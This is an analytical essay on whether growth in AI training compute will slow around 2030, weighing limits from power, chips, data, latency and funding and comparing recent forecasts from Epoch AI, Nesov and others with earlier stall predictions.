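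Compute would keep growing even if chips stopped getting faster. Without the 1.41-fold yearly gain in chip speed, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.5-fold, as long as developers kept adding chips and lengthening runs at the same pace. Bigger budgets would have to pay for all of that growth, because a dollar would buy no more compute than the year before. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have recently grown 3.5-fold a year, so spending would have to keep rising at that rate.

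## The arguments of 2024 to 2026 that growth will slow around 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (2024) is the starting point for much of the current argument about a slowdown, even though it concluded that training compute could probably keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Six more years of fourfold growth would bring them to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4.

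### Four possible bottlenecks

The researchers estimated how large a run each of four bottlenecks would allow by 2030.

| Bottleneck | Expected supply for one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
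| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

They expected power to run short first. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But they expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. The power needed would therefore rise only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts.

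On the supply side, they projected that American data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. One company might hold a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80 per cent of its share into a single training run, which comes to about 8 GW, though this is a guess at what a developer could do. Epoch AI later estimated that, in practice, training takes only about a third of AI's power, and experiments and inference take the rest.

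Chips came next. The run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and the central estimate was that 100 million could be available for it.

Data was the most uncertain of the four constraints. The web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, some 30 times the largest known training set of 2024. Under the Chinchilla rule, 30 times as much data supports 900 times as much compute, or about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Images and video might triple the available data. The estimate left out AI-generated data.

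Latency is the delay in getting a result from one chip to another. Training proceeds in steps, and in each step the data must pass through every layer of the network in order, forwards and then backwards. Adding chips doesn't remove that delay. Larger models have more layers and need more data, so at some size the steps take longer than nine months. Developers can reduce the number of steps by processing more data in each one, but only up to a point.

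### Why people read the study as a forecast of a wall

The largest run that the researchers thought feasible in 2030 is as large as the one the trend would reach that year. The researchers stopped at 2030 because they had chosen to study that period, so the match doesn't imply that growth would hit a ceiling then. Most of the ceilings would be higher in 2032, because utilities and chip makers would have had two more years to build.

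The researchers did not examine whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars that a suitable cluster would cost, so their study does not promise growth. Readers have also taken it for such a promise. The Decoder reported the conclusion and then went through the obstacles, while a link post on the forum LessWrong, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, added the answer "yes" to the title.

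They also did not show that the present pace could last. If the compute of the largest run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in spring 2029 and about 3 × 10^30 by the end of 2030, above the top of the range they estimated power would allow.

### Traffic between chips

Another calculation puts the first technical difficulty well before 2030. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, built a theoretical model of a three-month run on hardware like the H100. They found that utilisation starts to fall above about 10^28 FLOP. (Epoch AI's summary of the work gives 2 × 10^28.)

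Dividing the same training work among more chips increases the data they must move per operation. Training consists mainly of matrix multiplications, and each can be pictured as a three-dimensional block divided among the chips. A chip's arithmetic is proportional to the volume of its piece, while the data it must move is proportional to the piece's surface area. If a developer uses eight times as many chips, each side of a piece halves, and each operation requires twice as much data movement.

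With the fastest links already on sale, the problem would start at around 10^30 FLOP. Above about 10^31 FLOP, latency would make a training run infeasible even at low utilisation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought better hardware might raise these limits at most a hundredfold. To go further, developers would need much larger batches or networks with fewer, wider layers, and nobody knows how well either would work.

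If compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, runs would reach 10^28 FLOP in 2027, 10^30 in spring 2030 and 10^31 in autumn 2031. The 2027 date matters less than it seems, because a run whose utilisation falls by half needs twice as many chip-hours, which is expensive but possible, and the better links delay the problem until 2030. The calculation is also untested, since a proper experiment would take millions of chips.

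### Runs that can't get much longer

Epoch AI puts the limit on the length of training runs at about nine months. A developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, and beyond some point these advantages outweigh the extra training time gained by starting earlier.

Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *k* per year and that the model must be ready by a fixed date. Starting *L* years before that date gives *L* years of computation, but with technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−kL). The product is greatest when

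L = 1 ÷ k

Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year and cheaper hardware a 1.35-fold gain. At those rates, *k* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's median. Developers would have reason to train for less time if algorithms improved faster, since the best length would be about 12 months with a twofold gain each year and under 6 months with a sixfold gain.

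On current trends, runs reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in compute would then slow unless developers added chips faster, by building clusters more quickly or spreading a run over several sites. Developers can also add new chips during a run, so Epoch AI left rising budgets out of the calculation.

The 2024 study already assumed longer runs. In one of its examples, a single 5 GW campus reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP, but only by training for over 300 days, which is longer than this limit allows.

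### A rising share of the world's chips

Epoch AI puts growth at 2.5-fold a year for sales of AI chips and fivefold a year for the compute used in the largest training runs. At those rates, each record run has to use a larger share of the world's chips than the last. Longer runs can make up part of the difference until about 2027. If run length grows 1.4-fold a year, compute per run can grow 3.5-fold a year (2.5 × 1.4) without using a larger share of chips.

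Developers can still take a larger share of the world's AI computing power. Josh You estimated for Epoch AI in May 2026 that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together were using 15 to 20 per cent. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the two companies start with 20 per cent and their computing power quadruples each year while the world's stock triples, they will have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five.

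The size of a training run is also limited by how many chips its developer has. At 40 per cent utilisation, all the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could have performed about 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. A run on the trend of fivefold annual growth would have needed about a fifth of them. If OpenAI's compute keeps quadrupling each year, that share grows by 25 per cent a year and reaches about half by the end of 2029. If OpenAI's growth then falls to the industry's 2.5-fold a year, the share doubles annually, and a run would need all the company's chips by the end of 2030.

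The date depends on when OpenAI's growth slows. If it slowed at the end of 2027, the run would need all of OpenAI's chips by autumn 2029. Training for nine months instead of three would delay either date by about a year and a half. But OpenAI was unwilling to give even half of its chips to a single run for GPT-5, so the practical limit probably comes earlier.

You's conclusion was that growth in the leading developers' compute would eventually slow to the growth rate of chip production. To keep their compute growing fourfold after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thought this possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

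He predicted slower growth, but also wrote that there was no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would still buy new chips every year, the chips would still improve, and researchers could still train new models.

### When the money stops growing

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov bases his argument on the cost of a whole training system. The systems that trained the largest models of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s and cost $4 billion to $5 billion to build. He estimates that OpenAI's Abilene site will cost $22 billion to $28 billion, so costs are rising about 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is slightly more than the five largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026 on all their data centres and other long-lived assets.

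Nesov thinks nobody will pay that much unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. He projects a 2,000-fold increase in the largest systems between 2022 and 2028. At the slower rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

One commenter started from the supply of chips and predicted a milder slowdown. He estimated near-term compute growth of about 3.4-fold a year by multiplying growth in performance per unit of chip area (1.35-fold), in chip production (1.65-fold) and in the share going to one run (1.5-fold). Later, he expected growth of 1.56-fold a year, combining 1.2-fold from better chips and 1.3-fold from more production. Another commenter pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins could shrink, making chips much cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60 per cent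 fall in the cost of a system would save less than three years out of 22.

I think the weaker assumption is that budgets stop growing altogether. Before the AI boom, the big technology companies raised their capital expenditure by 32 per cent a year. If training budgets grew at that rate after 2028, the largest systems would grow about 1.85-fold a year and the second 2,000-fold increase would take 12 years instead of 22, which would still be a severe slowdown.

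Nesov also expects text to run out sooner than the 2024 study projected. Many recent models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, which saves compute but requires more data. He estimates that a model using 1/32 of its parameters for each token would train best on 240 tokens per parameter in use, compared with 20 under the Chinchilla rule. At that ratio, the same amount of text supports only a twelfth as much compute, and 400 trillion tokens would be enough for about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

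Developers can soften this by using more of the network for each token or by repeating data, since up to about five passes work nearly as well as new text. They can also spend the compute on video or on training models to reason. Nesov doubted in 2025 that reasoning training would create many new abilities, but he expected the answer to be clear by 2028.

OpenAI's own plans pointed to a slowdown at about the same time. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) converted the company's reported spending projections through 2030 into compute. Projected compute growth stayed near its historical rate until about 2028 and then slowed.

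Whitfill and colleagues also estimated how this slowdown would affect AI's abilities, measured by the length of software tasks an AI agent can complete. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of task length. Agents that succeed half the time at month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The result depends on the strong assumption that better algorithms come only from more experiments. If AI systems take over much of the research and need less compute to make progress, the delay could be much shorter.

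### Longer waits for bigger projects

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors would expand compute in stages, waiting to see what each stage earned before paying for the next. Bigger stages take longer to build, so growth can slow even while investors have money left.

| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
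| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have an advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

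The delays have to accumulate to account for those five years. A single delay isn't enough, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 orders of magnitude, which adds only 1.8 years to the lead time and gives a date of about 2032. Suppose instead that a 2.2-fold step now takes a year, that each later step takes about four months longer than the one before, and that no step begins until the previous one has finished. The next five steps then take ten years and bring OpenAI to about $770 billion in 2035.

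So the argument depends on whether developers wait for one project's results before starting the next. Meta began clearing land for Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana, in December 2024, ten months before the first chips began running at Prometheus, its previous flagship site. A company that doesn't wait avoids most of the accumulated delay but risks building something it doesn't need.

Epoch AI acknowledged other ways around the problem. xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay for everything at once. The article's claim also applied only to a developer's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of it.

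### Early results

As an example of a slow project, the lead-time article described Hyperion as a cluster of more than 1.5 GW, expected in late 2029 or 2030 after a lead time of four to five years. The dashboard now projects 3.7 million H100-equivalents at Hyperion by January 2028. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, a page updated in September 2026, gives 4.1 million for the same date.

The scope seems to be about the same. The newer projection covers only a first phase, but that phase's 1.63 GW of power for computing equipment is enough to match the article's description. The first phase also fits the original electricity plan. Fortune (2026) reports that the utility, Entergy, planned three gas plants before Meta prepared to enlarge the project, and Epoch AI ties the first phase to the completion of three gas turbines. Meta now talks of 5 GW, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that it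 will build that much at this site. The 5 GW version is a different project from the one the old date referred to.

On the newer schedule, Hyperion would take three years from land clearing to operation and would open about two years earlier than the article predicted. This weakens Hyperion as an example more than it weakens the article's general estimate, which was two to three years for a project this size. No chips are running at Hyperion yet. The opening date comes from a Meta blog post, and Epoch AI expects the site to have grid power but no working data centre in December 2026.

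Another of the article's examples is roughly on schedule. The developer Crusoe aimed to expand OpenAI's Abilene campus to 1.2 GW in 2026, two years after construction began. According to Epoch AI, the campus had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in May and is due to reach a million in November. OpenAI's compute spending has so far gone against the article's forecast. It was growing 2.2-fold a year when the article came out, and Epoch AI now estimates that it is growing threefold a year.

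However, plans for the largest sites show a slowdown. If the record for computing power at one site kept doubling every seven months from Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, it would reach 6 million by January 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site by then to be Hyperion, at about 4 million, which implies a doubling every 10 or 11 months.

This would hold even if Hyperion opened late, because Epoch AI expects a site in Cedar Rapids to have 3.5 million by November 2027. Epoch could be missing a larger project, since its data cover only 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. But gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so another site of Hyperion's size would probably be visible from the air by now.

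### The case for continued growth

Two broad reviews are more optimistic. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by over 30 countries, says it is technically feasible for training compute to keep growing at its present rate until around 2030. If compute grew fivefold a year for five more years, the largest runs would become about 3,000 times bigger. Starting from Grok 4, that would be a run of 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP, more than seven times what the 2024 study called feasible and close to the top of its range for what power supply would allow.

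Bengio and colleagues don't predict that growth will slow around 2030, but they warn that companies may cut back sharply if their investments don't earn enough. They expect the next generation of models to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion to train. They consider all four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, plausible: AI progress by 2030 could stall, slow, continue or accelerate.

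Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* goes further and says that exponential growth will "likely continue to 2030 across all key trends". It says growth could depart from this trend if investors or regulators turn against it, if chips or energy run short, or if AI automates much of its own development. The November 2026 dashboard also says that the trends it lists, including those in training compute and cost, "appear set to continue through 2030".

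If "through 2030" includes that whole year, the forecast is hard to believe. If costs rose 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's, a single final training run would cost more than $450 billion by the end of 2030, nearly half of what the world now spends on AI infrastructure in a year. At the start of 2030, the figure would be about $140 billion. You's analysis, published by the same institute six months before the dashboard, says the scaling of compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". Epoch AI's researchers evidently disagree with one another, mostly about how much money AI will earn.

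### Power, memory and finance in 2026

Power has so far been easier to get than the 2024 study predicted. The researchers thought a campus of 1 to 5 GW would be possible by 2030, and by mid-2026 Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana already had about 1.1 GW, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW across all its sites and expects to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, while the study projected only about 10 GW for the best-supplied company in 2030. Building power stations is harder than planning them, though, and new transmission lines typically take about ten years.

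There is less evidence on memory. In 2024 manufacturers had sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they could make until 2026, and much of the growth in supply came from factories that switched from making ordinary memory. The study assumed that memory and packaging together would let the production of AI chips grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year. If each year's new chips are 44 per cent faster than the last year's, as the study also assumed, 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power implies that the number of chips is growing by about 74 per cent a year, well within that range. But memory now makes up most of the cost of a chip's components, so it could still limit growth before packaging does.

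Finance looks tighter. You calculated that spending on AI infrastructure was heading for almost 1 per cent of gross world product in 2026 and taking most of the operating profits of the companies that led it. Even Meta brought in outside money for Hyperion. The Next Web puts the initial financing at $27 billion and reports that Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm, owns 80 per cent of the project. Epoch AI expects the first phase alone to cost $61.8 billion. Lenders that own most of a data centre will have a large say in whether the next one goes ahead.

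Demand is still strong enough to attract investors. GPU rents had risen about 30 per cent in 2026 by the time of You's piece in May, and Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing power at xAI's data centres. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. High rents encourage investors to build, but they also make long training runs more costly. Greater efficiency may offset some of that cost. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power behind it grew only 2.6-fold.

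In 2026 safety became a cause of delay that the forecasts of 2018 to 2023 had not listed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards.

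## How the 2030 arguments compare with the earlier forecasts

The people who now expect growth to slow around 2030 have dropped many of the assumptions that made earlier forecasts wrong. They start from slower growth, most of them allow for cheaper chips, and some let the supply of chips grow with demand. But they still assume that growth will reach the limit of what somebody is willing to pay, and several earlier forecasters made their worst mistakes about that limit.

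| Forecast | Growth extrapolated | Whose money sets the cap | Can supply respond? | Cheaper hardware counted? | Date to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | compute, 11x a year | one company, or a government at 1% of GDP | no | yes | 3.5–10 years at most |
| Pesenti, 2019 | cost, 10x | one company | no | no | none |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | compute, 11.5x | nobody's in particular, up to all of US GDP | no | only as a check | within 3 years |
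| Epoch AI, 2022 | compute, 4x | a government, at 1% of GDP | no | yes | most likely about 2030 |
| Nesov, 2025 | cost of a training system, 2.35x | one company's investors | not the constraint | yes | after 2028 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | one developer's spending, 2.2x | investors who wait for results | yes, with growing delays | no | trillion-dollar cluster in 2035, not 2030 |
| You for Epoch AI, 2026 | leading developers' compute, 4x | the world economy | yes | yes | no firm date |

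The most important difference is the growth rate. On Carey's figures, the cost of the largest training run was rising six- to ninefold a year, while Epoch AI now puts the rise at 3.5-fold, so the same money would sustain the trend for much longer. But Carey, Lohn and Musser all extrapolated a trend that had probably ended before they wrote, and the highest known cost of a run has not risen since July 2025. If the 3.5-fold trend has also ended, today's forecasters are again calculating when a trend that no longer exists would become unaffordable.

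Hardware gains complicate the lead-time argument, which says that bigger projects take longer and so delay the next round of investment. Epoch AI described OpenAI's stock of compute as growing 2.2-fold a year, but calculated that figure from spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. At the recent rate of improvement in chips, 2.2 times the money buys about 3.3 times the computing power. If a trillion-dollar cluster slips from 2030 to 2035, five more years of chip improvement at that rate would make it about seven times as powerful as it would have been in 2030.

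The same article's central estimate is hard to grade because its figures are inconsistent. It estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times, but near the end it says the added time might be four months "instead of 8 months". Its claim that training runs could have another year or two of fivefold growth is easier to check.

Old and new forecasters also tend to agree that compute growth will fall back to roughly the pace of Moore's law once budgets can no longer grow rapidly. Carey, Epoch AI in 2022 and Nesov all described a slowdown in which budgets stop growing, or grow no faster than the economy, and the remaining growth comes from cheaper chips. The compute record roughly followed this pattern between 2017 and 2021, but not afterward, and none of these forecasters gave much reason for budgets to go from rapid growth to almost none.

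### Carey's formula with present numbers

Carey divided headroom by the yearly growth of run cost, with both in orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.5-fold a year is 0.54 orders of magnitude. A $1 billion run is two orders of magnitude below $100 billion and three below $1 trillion, so:

2 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 3.7 years to $100 billion

3 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 5.5 years to $1 trillion

The $1 billion is an assumption, about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4 and a little below the cost implied by outside guesses about Mythos 5. The caps are also assumptions. In the table, $20 billion is Carey's private ceiling, and $330 billion is about 1 per cent of American GDP today.

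| Starting cost | Yearly growth | Years to $20 billion | To $100 billion | To $330 billion | To $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $490 million (Grok 4) | 3.5x | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| $1 billion | 3.5x | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| $2.6 billion (where the trend would be by now) | 3.5x | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| $1 billion | 2.4x (average since 2016) | 3.4 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| $1 billion | 1.41x (doubling every two years) | 8.6 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 19.9 |

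If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, raising the cap tenfold delays the date by 1.8 years, and changing the starting cost by a factor of five moves it by 1.3 years. Counting from November 2026, the $100 billion run arrives between autumn 2029 and early 2031 for any of the three starting costs. The forecast of trouble around 2030 therefore holds across those starting costs, but it depends on the growth rate. At 2.4-fold a year the date moves to early 2032, and at Cotra's doubling every two years it moves to 2040, the year she expected.

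In 2018 the formula predicted a stall in about four years, and with a $100 billion cap it does so again today. The two predictions match only because the cap was raised. With Carey's original $20 billion cap, the formula now predicts a stall in 2.4 years. There are decent reasons to raise the cap, since Amazon alone had capital expenditure of $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost four times Carey's figure (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). But a forecaster who may raise the cap whenever costs approach it can keep predicting a stall in four years indefinitely.

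The higher caps are also less realistic than they look, because they are amortised costs. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used, hardware loses about 8 per cent of its value in three months and 22 per cent in nine. Leaving out electricity, a $100 billion run would therefore require about $1.3 trillion of hardware for three months, or $460 billion for nine. A $1 trillion run would require $4.6 trillion of hardware even if it lasted nine months. That is about a seventh of American GDP, so the last column of the table is not realistic for the present economy.

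Carey measured 3.3 orders of magnitude of headroom below his ceiling for private spending, and developers have already used much of it. Grok 4 may have cost $600 million to $2 billion, counting preliminary experiments, as Carey did. That leaves 1.0 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about two to three years of growth at 3.5-fold a year.

### AI spending as a share of the economy

In 2018 the largest training run was too small to show up in the national accounts. A single run still is, because its $490 million cost is about 0.0015 per cent of American GDP, but total investment in AI infrastructure is now large enough to show up.

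Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent on a year earlier. By Fitzgerald's count, they plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) forecasts another $65 billion from Oracle, which would bring the total to about $795 billion.

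American GDP is about $33 trillion a year. It grew at an annual rate of 6.2 per cent in the third quarter, before adjusting for inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

$795 billion ÷ $33 trillion ≈ 2.4%

Wachter and Wachter also put spending at 2.4 per cent of GDP in 2026, using slightly lower figures for both. They put the share at 0.6 per cent in 2022 and expect 3.4 per cent in 2027, though no company has given formal guidance for that year.

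The ratio is rough, as they acknowledge, because it divides worldwide spending by American output. Epoch AI uses a narrower measure, which counts data-centre construction and networking inside the United States, plus spending on computers above its 2015–2022 trend. It reports that AI infrastructure spending by this measure rose from 0.7 per cent of GDP before the boom to 1.4 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Apricitas (2026) gets about 3.5 per cent by counting all American investment in data centres, computers and software, much of which has nothing to do with AI.

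Estimates of past booms also vary. Carey put Apollo at about 0.5 per cent of GDP, while Epoch AI puts its peak at 0.8 per cent. For telecoms around 2000, the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky gives 1 per cent, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing*, gives 1.2 per cent, and Wachter and Wachter give 1.5 per cent. Kedrosky puts railways at 6 per cent in the late 1800s, but a column in The Washington Times (2026) compares AI's 2.5 per cent with the railway boom of the 1850s. The claim that the AI boom is as big as the railway boom can therefore be accurate or far off, depending on which railway boom is meant.

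At 2.4 per cent, AI investment is three to five times Apollo's share, about twice that of telecoms, and two-fifths of the later railway figure. On the narrower 1.4 per cent it is level with telecoms and roughly double Apollo. Either way, comparing AI with Apollo no longer gives a forecaster a ceiling, because the industry as a whole has passed it. (Carey applied the comparison to a single run, and no run is anywhere near it.)

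If the companies' capital expenditure kept growing 70 per cent a year while GDP grew 5 or 6 per cent, its share of GDP would reach the later railway figure in 2028. Analysts instead expect spending to level off after 2027. The consensus forecasts in Vanguard's chart rise from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Slok puts this plateau at roughly 3 per cent of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029.

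That is a forecast that spending will stall, and it gives a figure for every year, so it is easier to check than most forecasts in this debate. It does not imply that compute will stall. If companies spent the same amount each year and a dollar kept buying 49 per cent more computing power each year, they would still add about 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before. Growth would be well below the present 2.5-fold, and the compute used in training runs could grow faster only if they took a larger share of the total.

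The analysts have forecast this poorly so far. Their consensus for 2026 rose by half, from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). By Fitzgerald's count, the companies' own plans already came to at least $640 billion in January.

But investment now takes up nearly all of the companies' operating cash flow, a constraint that nobody faced in 2018. In the first nine months of 2026 the four companies invested $496.7 billion and took in $498.0 billion of cash from their operations, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier they had invested 64 per cent of that cash. Raising the share from 64 to 100 per cent let investment grow much faster than cash flow, but the companies can't repeat that increase. Either investment growth now slows to the growth rate of cash flow,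 which was 24 per cent, or outsiders fund the difference, as some already do. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they spent more on assets than their operations brought in.

### The argument from past failure

People have predicted a stall before and been wrong, but that alone doesn't mean the 2030 predictions are probably wrong too.

Forecasters who treat budgets or supply chains as fixed will miss how both can grow, as many did. Pesenti and the tournament's superforecasters expected budgets to stay small, but companies soon spent far more. TSMC eased the packaging shortage by adding machines, and lenders financed what Anthropic could not pay for itself.

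Investors and lenders are still financing growth in AI compute. Epoch AI points out that lenders arranged much of Anthropic's debt in early 2026, before its revenue jumped, so they were betting on growth they had not yet seen. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone call the chip deal the first in a programme to finance more than 20 gigawatts of equipment through 2028. Google ended September with $924 billion of future purchase commitments. Such commitments make a sudden stop in the next year or two unlikely, though companies can renegotiate contracts when they get into trouble.

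The first problem with the argument is that some of the forecasts said to have "been wrong" were correct. Carey was right that a specific trend could not last, as were Lohn and Musser. Most of the failed forecasts, including Pesenti's ceiling, were claims that budgets would stay small or that growth would soon fall to something like Moore's law. Counting the correct forecasts of a trend break as failures makes the list of failures much longer than the evidence supports.

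The failures are not independent of one another either. Epoch AI reused Carey's method in 2022 and cited his paper and the Georgetown report. One of the tournament teams relied on a post from the site that had published Carey's work.

Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for guessing the next outcome from a short run of similar cases, gives a rough idea of how much it matters whether the failures were independent. After *n* failures out of *n*, the chance that the next forecast fails is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). That is 83 per cent if the four failures were independent, and 75 per cent if they amount to only two independent ones. Neither figure is very reliable, because the rule assumes that all the cases are alike, and these forecasts differ.

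The 2030 arguments differ from the earlier forecasts because there is now less room for growth than when those forecasts were made. The cost of the most expensive training run rose about 330-fold from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4. Another 330-fold rise would bring it to about $160 billion, and a nine-month run at that cost would use about $740 billion of hardware, nearly as much as the five largest spenders plan to invest in 2026. A third rise of the same size would bring the cost to over $50 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Growth like that of the past eight years could perhaps happen once more, but not twice unless the economy changes drastically.

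This doesn't give a date. Costs would reach $160 billion in early 2030 if they had risen 3.5-fold a year since Grok 4, and in 2033 at the average pace since AlphaGo Zero. But a long run of failed stall forecasts can't make the next one steadily less credible, because growth past each forecast date leaves less room for further growth.

The failure of earlier forecasts should count most against new ones that repeat their mistake. Nesov's forecast partly repeats it, since he assumes that budgets will rise quickly until about 2028 and then stop. You's argument is much less vulnerable to this criticism. He already includes rapid growth in the supply of chips, so the fact that supply responds to demand is not an objection to his argument.

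The lead-time argument falls somewhere in between, since its forecasters expect investors to slow down but not to stop. As an example of investors' caution, they cite Sam Altman's attempt in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, which investors and chip makers met with disbelief. That is fair evidence against a single enormous leap, but little evidence against a series of smaller steps, which is how the companies got to $795 billion a year. There is now a slight sign of delay. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

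People also draw opposite conclusions from older booms. The Washington Times column treats the railways as proof that investment on this scale is not excessive. Slok points to telecoms, where investment collapsed after 2000 and pushed the economy into a mild recession. A reader of Apricitas who ran a business in the dot-com years replies that telecoms companies laid fibre that stayed dark for years, while AI companies use every chip as soon as they can switch it on. This difference is real and shows that demand is strong now, but spare capacity appears only after demand falls short of expectations.

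The comparison with railways is also weak because railways lasted a century, while data centres need new hardware often, as Kedrosky argues in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces. Google's accounts support this, since about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. A railway company could stop investing and still have a railway, but an AI company that stops buying chips falls behind within a few years. This gives it a reason to keep spending, but also makes the spending harder to sustain.

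Wachter and Wachter offer a more formal case for continued growth. They assume that companies invest only if they expect at least to break even, and work backwards from planned spending to the productivity gain that would justify it, a factor of about 2.7 in the AI sector. They then assume a 50 per cent chance each year, for two years, of another gain as large. The result is 5 to 58 percentage points of extra GDP growth by 2030. Growth near the top of that range would make 1 per cent of GDP a much larger sum, and every cap in Carey's formula would rise with it. But the method infers what executives believe, assuming they act sensibly, so it would also have implied a productivity boom in telecoms in 1999.

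Confident forecasts of continued growth also have a bad record. Brockman's forecast of compute for 2023 was too high by a factor of about a thousand, while the superforecasters' median forecast of cost for 2024 was too low by a factor of 13. Brockman was forecasting over a longer period, but his error was also larger per year, at about fourfold compared with threefold. There is also no public sign of the $10 billion training run that Amodei thought possible by 2026. If Pesenti's mistake is a reason to doubt a slowdown in 2030, these forecasts are reasons to doubt that 3.5-fold growth in costs will last until then.
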